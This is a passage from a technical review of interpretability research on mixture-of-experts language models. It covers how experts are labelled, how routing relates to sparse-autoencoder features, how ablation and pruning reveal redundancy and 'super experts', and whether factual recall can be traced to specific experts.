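An expert might have a describable role if its neurons respond to fewer things and the router sends it only some tokens. Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens from the Pile through each model in passages of 32 tokens. They measured an expert's contribution to a token by the length of its output vector multiplied by its routing weight, $g_i\,\|E_i(x)\|$, and kept the 40 passages where each expert's contribution peaked highest. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model, read 20 of these passages, together with the three tokens that the expert's output most promoted at each peak, and wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. It then used the label to try to distinguish ten of the remaining 20 passages from ten on which other experts in the layer were highly active.

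Researchers labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an open model from Baidu. Most labels scored above 0.8, and in Qwen3 they often scored above 0.9. Many labels describe operations. One OLMoE expert in layer 1 continues chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine" and "-ase", and another in layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX. An ERNIE expert in layer 15 acts on conjunctions. In "boots and the like", for example, it responds to "and" and promotes "like". Other labels are closer to topics, such as patents and legal citations for an OLMoE expert in layer 4.

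Some experts have labels narrow enough to suggest stored knowledge. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 12 responds to the administrative geography of Iran (provinces, counties and districts) and promotes place names and stock phrases from census entries. The same layer has an expert labelled for sub-regions and state abbreviations, one for places in Japan and Korea, one for Spanish-language places and historical figures, and one for place names that follow a compass direction.

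The case studies show that an expert's input and output can suggest different specialities. Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so counting its input tokens would suggest that it specialises in function words. However, it receives these words in text about role-playing games, and it promotes terms such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon".

A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is right. The label for expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues examined the expert more closely, they found that it responded to fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa" and promoted similar-looking fragments. One of the passages it responded to most strongly contained the name of a financial website, GuruFocus. They concluded that the expert detects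 spelling patterns. Its label scored well because those patterns are common in the names the label describes.

A trigger-target test checked whether labelled experts affect the model's predictions, using 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, ten from each of three layers. Given only an expert's label, Gemini wrote 20 test cases for it. Each case has a trigger word, which should activate the expert, and a target word, which the expert's output should make more likely. One test sentence is "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The test then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each expert's output directly raised the target's score. The labelled expert ranked in the top eight on most of the cases written for it. On cases written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time.

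The useful finding is that the labels predicted expert selection on new sentences, and the selected expert often contributed the most to the expected word. A top-eight ranking is uninformative because OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution ranks there automatically. An absence rate of 80% on unrelated cases is also unremarkable, because an average OLMoE expert is absent from 87.5% of tokens. The method counts only what an expert adds directly to the final prediction and leaves out its effects on later layers.

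To measure specialisation without labels, Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. They scored how much the clusters that each expert received or promoted differed from the average for its layer, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In late layers, the tokens that experts promoted differed far more from the average with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They took this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks rather than represent broad topics. The inference is weak because splitting broad clusters into narrow ones never lowers this kind of score. An expert for biology in general would also score higher with more clusters.

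With 5,000 clusters, the bracket-closing expert scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and, on the same scale, 0.349 for those it promoted. This is consistent with an expert that receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens and performs one operation on them.

### Bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their October 2026 paper on RouterInterp, their method for explaining why a router selects an expert. Text contains far more narrow subjects and constructions, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that the micro-domains sharing an expert are related, as anatomy, diseases and surgery are, while the superposed specialisation hypothesis is that they are mostly unrelated.

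Their main argument for unrelated bundles is that superposition works best for features that seldom occur together. Bruises and diodes rarely appear in the same sentence, so an expert can use the same neurons for both, whereas two medical subjects that often appear together would interfere. If so, a router should send related subjects to different experts. Load balancing within small batches can have the same effect. Dai and colleagues had divided experts into smaller ones in the hope that each would hold related subjects.

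To test the hypotheses, they needed a way to identify micro-domains without choosing a list of topics in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f.$$

Each $d_f$ is a learned direction, $z_f$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. For any token, nearly all the $z_f$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as injuries or the names of electronic parts. For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. For gpt-oss-20b, they used publicly available autoencoders with 131,072 features, either 64 or 128 of them active per token.

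They first checked whether the features carry the information the router uses. For each expert, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the active features whether the router would select that expert. The figures below are macro-F1 scores, which are F1 scores averaged over the experts in one layer.

| Basis for the prediction | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
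| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Most active numbers in the hidden state | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Token identity predicts a good part of OLMoE's routing but much less of gpt-oss-20b's, so how strongly experts specialise by token varies between models. The autoencoder's features were the best predictors of routing in four of the five gpt-oss-20b layers tested. In layer 16, where the autoencoder reproduced the hidden state least accurately, their score fell to 0.44, and the most active dimensions of the hidden state predicted routing better.

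Routing also depended on many features together. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers limited to one active feature per token reached a macro-F1 of only 0.19. Lasy and colleagues see this as a sign of unrelated bundles, but many narrow features that together describe a single topic would produce the same pattern.

Their more direct test looks at how related the features behind one expert are. Let $s_n$ be the router's score for expert $n$, and let $\tau_n$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert $n$ if the margin

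$$m_n = s_n - \tau_n$$

is positive. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature raises this margin. They gave the highest rank to features that raise it more on tokens where the router selects the expert than on tokens where it doesn't. They kept the top 20 for each expert and allowed each feature to belong to only one expert. A language model described every feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

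If an expert had one topic, its 20 features should fall into a single cluster. If its features were a random assortment and the 50 clusters were equally large, they should fall into about 16.6 clusters. On average, they fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's layer 15 and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b's layer 20. By this measure, experts are much more varied than the topic hypothesis predicts, but their features are more closely related than randomly selected features would be.

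Several choices affect these numbers. An expert for geography could score well above 1 if the algorithm put rivers, cities and borders in different clusters. The count gives a rarely active feature as much weight as one that accounts for half of the expert's selections. No two experts can share a feature, so if an expert's best geography features are assigned to another expert, its list must include other features instead. However, 16.6 is the most that chance can give. A random set of features would fall into fewer clusters if the clusters were unequal in size, so real experts may be closer to random than the comparison suggests.

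Lasy and colleagues illustrated the method with a randomly chosen expert, expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Its bundle of features includes words for bruises, blisters and other injuries, punctuation in code and legal citations, the endings of company names such as "Leica Microsystems GmbH", and the names of electronic parts such as diodes and resistors.

They then tested whether written explanations of such bundles help predict routing. For each of an expert's 45 best features, they collected passages in which the feature is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it doesn't. One language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a description based on these contrasts. Another, GPT-5.6 Luna, used the description to predict whether the expert ran in each of 100 passages, 15 in which it did and 85 in which it didn't. The average F1 score was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and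 0.60 on OLMoE. A list of the 100 tokens most often associated with each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34.

Descriptions written by a language model reached 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, whether they were based on lists of frequent word pairs or on full passages. Those based on word pairs were too narrow, while those based on passages were too broad. Grouping the evidence by feature improved both precision and recall, to 0.47 and 0.64 with the 64-feature autoencoders. Even so, predictions that an expert will run, based on its RouterInterp description, are wrong slightly more often than they are right. Two human judges agreed with each other on 81% of a sample of 150 passages, and the automatic judge, a language model, agreed with human judges on 86%, so an unreliable automatic judge is unlikely to explain the errors.

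### Why the two accounts disagree

The scores of 0.8 and 0.49 look like a direct conflict, but they answer different questions.

| | Labels from strongest output | Labels from selection |
|---|---|---|
| What the label should predict | Passages in which the expert's contribution peaks | Any passage in which the router selects the expert |
| Evidence for the label | 20 passages and the tokens the expert promotes | Passages grouped under 45 features, with counterexamples |
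| Test passages | 10 positive, 10 negative | 15 positive, 85 negative |
| Score for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Typical score | Above 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.60 |

The largest difference is in the choice of passages. In two million tokens, an average OLMoE expert runs about 250,000 times. Herbst and colleagues took the 40 passages where each expert was most active, wrote its label from 20 of them, and tested the label on another ten. Their labels therefore describe an expert at its most active. An expert could close LaTeX brackets in all of those passages and do many other things in the rest of its runs.

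Some of the paper's failed labels fit this explanation. For expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the explainer labelled it an expert for common abbreviations. The label scored 0.46 because it didn't cover the other passages, which included the beginnings of "Answers" and "jungle", the drive letters of file paths, and a web address. In another case, the explainer was given a few words such as "defeat" and "prevail" and labelled the expert as one for verbs of achievement, although it responded to verbs in general after words like "can" or "to". That label scored 0.18.

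Lasy and colleagues ran the same labelling prompt under their own scoring rules. The resulting labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where they did worse than the list of 100 tokens. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. The fall from 0.8 to 0.31 overstates the difference, because positive passages make up a much smaller share of the second test and its judge is stricter. Lasy and colleagues say the two sets of scores are not comparable. Their test does show that a description of an expert's peak activity is a poor predictor of when the router will select that expert.

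The reverse could also be true. If an expert contributes almost nothing on many of the tokens it receives, a list of every token routed to it would make its work look more varied than it is. Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring what experts contribute on ordinary text.

Zhuo and colleagues provided one in November 2026 for layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the output of the expert layers, whereas Lasy and colleagues had used the hidden state before routing. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, the strength of an active feature splits exactly into a constant and one term per selected expert:

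$$z_f = b_f + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, (w_f \cdot E_i(x)),$$

where $w_f$ is the vector that the autoencoder uses to detect feature $f$. Keeping only the positive terms, Zhuo and colleagues calculated each expert's share of every feature on validation text of 1.5 billion tokens.

The selected experts' contributions to a feature were much more uneven than their routing weights. In layer 30, the eight routing weights ranged on average from 0.07 for the smallest to 0.23 for the largest, while the experts' shares of a feature's positive total ranged from 0.5% to 51%. Most of the selected experts therefore add little to any one feature, and one cannot tell from a log of selections which ones contribute most.

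An expert counted as dominant for a feature if its share, averaged over the text, was at least 20%. In layer 30, 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, 23% had two and 14% had none. Most pairs of experts shared almost no features. In GPT-5.5's interpretations of up to 2,000 sampled features per expert, most experts concentrated on a few themes. The experts fell into 11 broad domains, with code, mathematics and text formatting among the largest. Experts in the same domain covered different parts of it. For instance, one handled Java and Android, and another handled front-end web code.

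This supports specialisation by narrow subject and is the strongest evidence against the bundle hypothesis so far, but it isn't conclusive. A summary of 2,000 features brings out common themes and can hide an unrelated minority of the kind the bundle hypothesis predicts. The two studies also had no model in common, because Zhuo and colleagues tested only Qwen3, which Lasy and colleagues did not test. Alibaba balanced Qwen3's load over large, varied batches, which leaves experts more room to specialise by topic, while OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

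Newer or better models may not be easier to map. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, another ICML 2026 paper, uses sparse autoencoders to define an index of how far experts specialise by meaning. The index did not rise steadily during training or keep rising as models became better at predicting text.

### Groups of experts

These studies all try to interpret one expert at a time. But in a model that selects six experts in each of its 27 expert layers, a token passes through 162 routed experts, so the meaning might lie in their combination. Tang and colleagues (EACL 2026) looked for such combinations in DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Microsoft's open model Phi-3.5-MoE.

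They used 2,812 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, in mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology. For every question, they added up each expert's routing weights over all the tokens. This gave a table $X$ with one row per expert and one column per question. They then approximated it as a product,

$$X \approx D R,$$

in which each column of $D$ is a group of experts that tend to run together, possibly in different layers, and $R$ records how strongly each question uses each group. A second round of the same procedure split the groups into finer ones. In one physics problem about radioactive decay, a broad group handled the mathematical material, and two finer groups divided it into numbers and symbols.

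The groups concentrated on one academic domain more than single experts did. This is partly expected, because a combination of experts occurs in fewer contexts than any of its members. Pruning experts gave better evidence of specialisation. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 21.7% of its original value when Tang and colleagues removed the mathematics groups, but by 5.7% when they kept the experts in those groups and pruned others. In both tests, keeping or removing one subject's groups affected accuracy in related subjects, such as physics and computer science for mathematics, more than in distant ones.

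These results show that a log of expert combinations can carry information about subject matter that a log of single experts lacks. However, the domains are as broad as university departments, and the results do not show that each group has a clear meaning. GPT-4 wrote the group descriptions, and Tang and colleagues say that they did not verify them quantitatively and that readers should treat them as suggestive.

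By contrast, *The Illusion of Specialization*, another analysis of groups, describes a "standing committee", a compact set of routed experts that dominates selection across the subjects of MMLU in three models. The two findings are compatible if a model uses a common core of experts for nearly all inputs and a set of other experts that varies with the input.

### From specialities to facts

None of these studies tested whether an expert stores a particular fact. The 58 probing concepts were features of grammar, notation and spelling, such as verbs and superscripts. Finding that a single neuron can detect superscripts gives little reason to expect that a single neuron or expert connects the Space Needle with Seattle.

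The labels come closer, because an expert for sub-regions and state abbreviations could plausibly help name a city. But such a label describes the type of word an expert promotes. Layer 44 is also near the end of a 48-layer model. If Meng and colleagues are right that middle layers retrieve facts, an earlier layer may already have written "Seattle" into the residual stream, and the expert in layer 44 may only strengthen it as a suitable continuation. Changing that expert could then weaken the answer without changing the part of the model that retrieved the fact.

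The spelling expert in layer 9 of OLMoE shows how easily a response to spelling can be confused with factual knowledge. One of the trigger-target sentences Gemini wrote for it, "The heavy traffic in Dhaka, Bangladesh", appears to test geographical knowledge, but an expert that responds to fragments of names could also promote the first token of "Bangladesh". Testing for factual knowledge would require sentences with similar spelling but different right answers.

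Even if the bundle hypothesis is true, a fact could still be local to one expert. For example, a feature for Seattle might very reliably predict which expert is selected, even if that expert also handles bruises and diodes. Similarly, other researchers have linked experts to a language, to code or to the refusal of harmful requests, and Lasy and colleagues point out that such a link shows that the expert takes part in the behaviour but doesn't show what else it does.

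Even the narrow subjects that experts in Qwen3 specialise in are much broader than a single fact. Judging by figures from Zhuo and colleagues, an expert in layer 30 is dominant for about 9,000 features on average. One expert they describe covers geography and weather. It would be a sensible place to start looking for facts about the Space Needle, but changing its weights could affect thousands of other features, including some about rain.

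## Whether the experts used most are the ones that matter

Suppose a log shows that the router keeps sending text about cities to the geography and weather expert in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Only an intervention such as ablation can test whether this expert is causally important, meaning that the model needs it to answer questions about cities.

How often an expert runs can overstate or understate the effect of intervening on it. An expert that runs all the time may duplicate what other experts in the routed set supply, and one that runs on very few tokens may do something the whole model relies on. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compare this to an older problem with attention weights. Researchers used to read the weights as explanations of a model's predictions, until tests showed that they did not predict what happens when the corresponding inputs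 change.

### Usage statistics against single ablations

Engmann and colleagues tested the premise one token at a time. For each token, OLMoE selects eight experts in a layer. The researchers ranked these eight by some statistic, such as how often the router picks each one across the whole corpus. They then set the top-ranked expert's output to zero and measured how much the loss rose, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. After restoring that expert, they did the same to the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic identifies the experts that matter, removing the top-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more.

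They tried four statistics in five layers each of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, an older Alibaba model that runs 4 of 60 routed experts and a shared one in each of its 24 layers. This gave 60 combinations, which they call cells, each with 200 positions from Wikipedia articles. They left the shared experts alone. As a control, they also ranked the experts by their routing weight for each token, which can be known only by running the model on that token.

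The effect size is Cohen's d, the average difference in damage divided by the spread of the differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.23 would mean that removing the top-ranked expert did more damage at about 59 positions in 100.

| Expert ranked by | Lowest d | Highest d | Cells with a positive d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the router selects it | −0.13 | 0.16 | 10 of 15 |
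| Average activation strength | −0.10 | 0.16 | 14 of 15 |
| Average routing weight when selected | −0.10 | 0.13 | 8 of 15 |
| Variability of activation | −0.10 | 0.22 | 12 of 15 |
| Routing weight for this token (control) | −0.11 | 0.23 | 13 of 15 |

None of the 60 cells passed the study's test for a reliable effect. The control passed only in the last layer of OLMoE, with a d of 0.231. The top row of the table matters most to someone reading a log. How often the router uses an expert is almost no help in telling which of the active experts a particular prediction depends on.

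The null result is a little weaker than Engmann and colleagues suggest. They describe the signs as inconsistent within each statistic, as expected from chance, but activation strength gave a positive difference in 14 of 15 cells. Activation strength probably carries some information, though too little to identify an important expert. With 200 positions per cell, the margins of error are about ±0.14, so small effects could easily go unnoticed.

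The contrast with the control is also weaker than it looks. The study required a second, rank-based test to agree with the main one, and it dismissed the 0.222 for variability in Qwen's last layer because the second test fell short. The control's one success is a similar case, with a rank-test p-value of 0.019 that would also miss the corrected threshold of 0.01.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher routing weights moved the residual stream further, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 in the five layers tested. But a large movement does not necessarily change the prediction. In OLMoE, how far an expert moved the residual stream did not clearly predict its effect on the output until the last layer.

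### How much a layer can lose

In another experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed the selected experts one after another, starting with the highest routing weight, at 500 positions in each of six layers. The table gives the average rise in loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Layer | 1 of 8 experts removed | 2 of 8 removed | 7 of 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
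| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 8% of its value, and a rise of 0.431 lowers it by about 35%. In the tested layers from 0 to 9, then, the model does nearly as well on average with one expert as with eight. Engmann and colleagues argue that this redundancy explains why pruning, the permanent removal of experts to save memory, can succeed with almost any rule for choosing which experts to remove. If nearly every removal is harmless, a rule can perform well without identifying the experts that matter.

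However, the average loss on general text is a poor guide to facts, because most tokens in a Wikipedia article are easy to guess from grammar and the preceding words. The median rise was below 0.02 nats even in layer 15, so the damage there falls on a minority of positions. In the worst 5%, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to 7% of its former value or less. Layer 9 looks harmless on average, but in its worst 5% of positions the loss rose by at least 0.7 nats, which cuts the probability to about half or less. If the token "Seattle" after a sentence about the Space Needle is one of those positions, the effect would be hard to see in the average. The experiment did not sort positions by whether they called for a fact.

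It also removed experts from only one layer at a time, so the other fifteen could compensate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, limited the number of experts used throughout OLMoE and tested it on questions about relations such as a country and its capital. With all eight experts, the right answer was among the model's top ten candidates for 83% of the questions. With four it was still 83%, and with three 81%, but with one it fell below 20%. A layer can lose most of its experts with little effect, but the model gets much worse when all of its experts are removed. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that switching off every expert in two small models raised perplexity from about 34 to 495 and 847.

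### What happens when half the experts go

The choice of selection rule matters when half of a model's experts are deleted. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved about 27% of a set of programming problems with a random half of its experts. All three random draws scored far below every informed criterion.

In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) compared published criteria for choosing which experts to remove from OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again removed half of the experts, then averaged accuracy over nine multiple-choice tests, on which guessing scores about 40.5%.

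| Model | Unpruned | Keep the most frequently used | Keep the highest frequency × output variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.8 | 43.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2 | 55.0 | 61.2 |

Keeping the most frequently used experts was the worst criterion on both models, and it left OLMoE performing little better than chance. This result directly tests the third premise across the whole model and contradicts it. It also limits what one can infer from Engmann's audit, because a statistic that hardly helps when removing one expert can still make a large difference when removing hundreds.

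On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one expert out of 1,664 accounts for most of the failure. The router seldom selects expert 54 in layer 3, so the frequency criterion deletes it. When Ali and colleagues put it back into the pruned model, accuracy rose by more than five points, closing 83% to 91% of the gap to the better criterion. Removing only this expert from the intact model lowered accuracy by 5.2 points more than removing another expert from the same layer. Perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76, another sign that a model can be seriously damaged with little change in its loss on general text.

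Su, Li and colleagues had already identified this expert in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) as one of a small class they named super experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts. Removing all three lowered its average benchmark score from 70.2 to 55.0 and raised its perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9, while removing three experts at random changed nothing. In Mixtral, removing a single expert out of 256 lowered the average score from 67.8 to 49.4.

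Super experts seem to matter because they produce a few extremely large values in the residual stream, not because they hold facts. Later attention layers use these values to create attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb attention not needed elsewhere. Without the super experts, the sinks collapse and attention is disrupted throughout the model. The same experts stand out on general prose, mathematics and code, both in the base model and after further training as a chatbot. If ablating one of them made the model get the Space Needle's location wrong, a researcher could easily mistake that expert for the place where the fact is stored.

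An earlier study of routing across layers found that one of Qwen3's three, expert 92 in layer 2, also has the most lasting influence on which experts later layers select. Such influence doesn't necessarily make an expert vital. Expert 9 in layer 1 of OLMoE has a similar influence on later routing, but when Ali and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 0.17 points, which is within the margin of error. The later layers presumably selected different experts and did about as well with them.

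### Recall of facts in a sparse and a dense model

Evidence about facts comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, who compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, the dense model from the same developers. They used 906 pairs of subjects and objects from 12 relations. Some of these are facts, such as countries and their capitals, but others concern spelling or social stereotypes. They scored each neuron by how much it raises the log-probability of the right answer $w$ when the model adds the neuron's output to the residual stream $x$:

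$$I = \log p(w \mid x + g\,m\,v) - \log p(w \mid x),$$

where $v$ is the vector the neuron writes, $m$ is its activation and $g$ is the routing weight of its expert. A dense model has no $g$. They then masked the highest-scoring parts and counted how often the right answer was still among the top ten candidates. The figures are relative drops, averaged over checkpoints saved during training.

| Masked part | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
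|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Ten most important attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the dense model concentrates its knowledge in a few components, while the sparse model spreads it over many and can still answer after losing the most important ones.

Another of their results seems to point the other way, toward concentrated knowledge in OLMoE. Between one checkpoint and the next, the 1% of neurons whose importance grew most accounted for 49% of the total gain in OLMoE, compared with 26% in OLMo. But this figure describes where importance grew during a stretch of training, while the masking experiment measures how well the finished circuit works without its top-scoring parts. Training can keep strengthening the same small core while the other 99% of neurons still hold enough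 to answer most questions. The score also rates each neuron separately, so if two neurons both promote "Ottawa", each gets a high score even though either one alone could be enough.

The comparison does not show that experts cause the difference, because the models also differ in other ways that could affect how they spread their knowledge. OLMoE has 16 layers and OLMo has 32. OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens, twice as many as OLMo, and its data contained more code and mathematics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data as a possible confound.

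The top 1% of neurons means something different in the two models. It is about 10,500 neurons in OLMoE and 3,500 in OLMo, but OLMoE runs only an eighth of its neurons on any one token, so many of the masked ones would have been idle anyway. The 96% drop in the dense model may also reflect general breakdown, since the paper reports no test of whether the masked model could still write ordinary text. The experiment does show that in OLMoE, masking the neurons that look most important for recall leaves nearly two thirds of recall intact.

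### Blocking the experts behind a relation

Li and colleagues used the same kind of score one year earlier to study whole experts. For each relation, they found the 100 most important neurons, ranked the routed experts by how many of these neurons each contained, and blocked the highest-ranked experts. They measured recall by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right answer is the model's top candidate, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. These are the scores before and after they blocked ten experts.

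| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Country and language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Person's name and birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Fruit and colour of its flesh | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Average change, all 12 relations | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.04 |

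Blocking one expert rarely changed the score much. Expert 56 in layer 13 of OLMoE ranks first for both capitals and birthplaces, but blocking it left the score for capitals at 1.00 and lowered the score for birthplaces only from 0.82 to 0.80. For capitals in Qwen1.5-MoE, blocking five experts lowered the score by 0.03, and blocking ten lowered it by 0.31. This pattern is what we would expect if the experts were redundant, with the score holding up until no adequate substitute is left.

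The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's drop as 76%, but the table shows a fall to 0.76, which is a drop of 24%. By the table's figures, Qwen lost more than OLMoE on capitals, although OLMoE was more fragile over all the relations. Li and colleagues attribute OLMoE's fragility to having fewer layers and no shared experts, but Mixtral also has no shared experts and was the most robust of the three.

The paper also describes the blocked experts as those with the most important neurons in the main text, but as the most frequently selected elsewhere. If the ranking used neurons, the experiment did not test usage counts. It would show that a better measure than counting finds experts with some causal importance in some models. The size of their effect is hard to judge because the paper does not compare them with ten experts chosen at random.

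The score also favours late layers, because it measures only what a neuron adds directly to the answer. The five top-ranked experts for each relation all lie in layers 10 to 15 of OLMoE's 16. An earlier expert that helped the model recognise a country's name would have been unlikely to rank among them.

A map based on the router's log would also miss the shared experts, which the log leaves out. In Qwen1.5-MoE, they contained about 75 of the 100 most important neurons, though they make up only half of the expert neurons that run on a token. Li and colleagues think shared experts do basic work, such as recognising that "Canada" is a country, and routed experts refine the result into "Ottawa".

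Further ablations show that the model needs both shared and routed experts. The right answer reached the top ten for 3% of the questions with the shared experts alone, for none with only the top-ranked routed expert in each layer, and for 82% with the two together. This is good evidence that the model depends on both kinds, but not that they play the particular roles suggested. If the shared experts did basic recognition of countries, many of the same neurons should matter for questions about capitals and questions about languages, but the important neurons in the shared experts typically overlapped by less than 5% between these two relations.

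These ablations also provide the best support for the router's ranking of experts. When Li and colleagues kept the shared experts and the second-ranked routed expert in place of the first, the figure fell from 82% to 4%. The second-ranked expert has a smaller routing weight, which may account for part of the fall. But the ranking for each token, which a usage count discards, clearly matters when there are no substitutes left. Engmann and colleagues could hardly detect its effect with the rest of the routed set in place.

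### What redundancy does to a map of usage counts

Experts can be redundant without being copies of one another. Ali and colleagues tried to predict each deleted expert's output from the best-matching survivor, allowing for any rescaling of the output's individual dimensions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with half of the experts deleted, the prediction was acceptable for 3 of those 832. When they planted 24 disguised copies in two models as a check, the method found all of them. So a model that still works without an expert usually has no copy of it. Either other experts must push the answer in the same direction by different means, or later layers must compensate for the missing expert.

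A map based on counts can include experts that don't affect the answer, and when experts are redundant, ablating them one at a time can miss the ones that matter. Suppose that four experts run on the last token of "The Space Needle is located in the city of". Three of them each add 2 points to the score of "Seattle", the fourth adds nothing, and "Seattle" needs 3 points to win. The log lists all four experts but doesn't show that one contributes nothing. Removing any one of the three useful experts leaves 4 points and the same answer, so in single ablations all four look irrelevant. The answer changes only when at least two of the useful experts are removed together.

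Counts of how often each expert runs also depend on the text used. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, split an expert's contribution into how often it runs, how large its routing weight is and how strong its output is. When they ranked experts on general text, code and mathematics, frequency made the rankings differ most. This is a defect when pruning a general-purpose model, but it can be an advantage when the model only has to write code, and they recommend keeping frequency in the score in that case. Counting which experts run most on text about cities may therefore help narrow the search for facts about cities, though the counts don't measure how important those experts are.

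Weighting the counts by routing weight and output strength gives a better estimate of how much a layer's output would change without an expert. In four models, this estimate and an exact calculation usually agreed on about 95% of the lowest-ranked experts. But changing one layer's output does not necessarily change the model's answer. Ali and colleagues swapped experts near the cut-off for deletion in OLMoE and compared the error in the layer's output with the change in the model's predictions. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.13 or 0.50, depending on what replaced the deleted experts.

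They also looked for the experts that OLMoE needs for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These experts were in the early and middle layers, where Engmann and colleagues found much redundancy, and their output was of ordinary strength. The evidence is weak because a half-pruned OLMoE scores only a few points above chance on MMLU. If the finding holds up, though, neither counting how often each expert is used nor measuring its output strength would identify the experts that a knowledge question depends on.

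## Tracing a single fact to its experts

Premise 4 is that recall of a given fact depends on a few experts, and on the same ones however someone asks for it. Two studies tested this on individual facts. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) damaged a model's recall and looked for an expert whose contribution would repair it. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) switched off experts in an undamaged model to see whether it could still recall the fact.

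### Restoring an answer and breaking it

In activation patching, researchers run a model on an intact prompt and save its internal values. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, copy one saved value into this second run and see whether the right answer returns. If it does, the value was sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a value from the corrupted run into the intact run tests whether the original value was necessary, as does ablation.

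A component can pass an ablation test and fail a restoration test, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two components that feed an answer. If the answer needs both, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one has no effect because the other takes over. Redundant experts resemble the second case, so restoration can reveal experts that single ablations miss.

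A restored component's output also reflects the work of earlier layers, because it was saved from a run in which those layers were intact. If layer 20 retrieves "Seattle" and layer 44 passes it on, restoring layer 44's output can bring back the answer even though layer 20 is still corrupted.

### Tracing one prompt

Lu and colleagues presented their study at the language-processing conference EMNLP in October 2026. They took their facts from CounterFact, the collection of records that Meng and colleagues built to test editing. One prompt is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". The right next token is "Virginia", and the record also supplies a false alternative, "Milan". A token's logit is the raw score that the model gives it before turning the scores into probabilities. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly the model prefers the right answer by the difference

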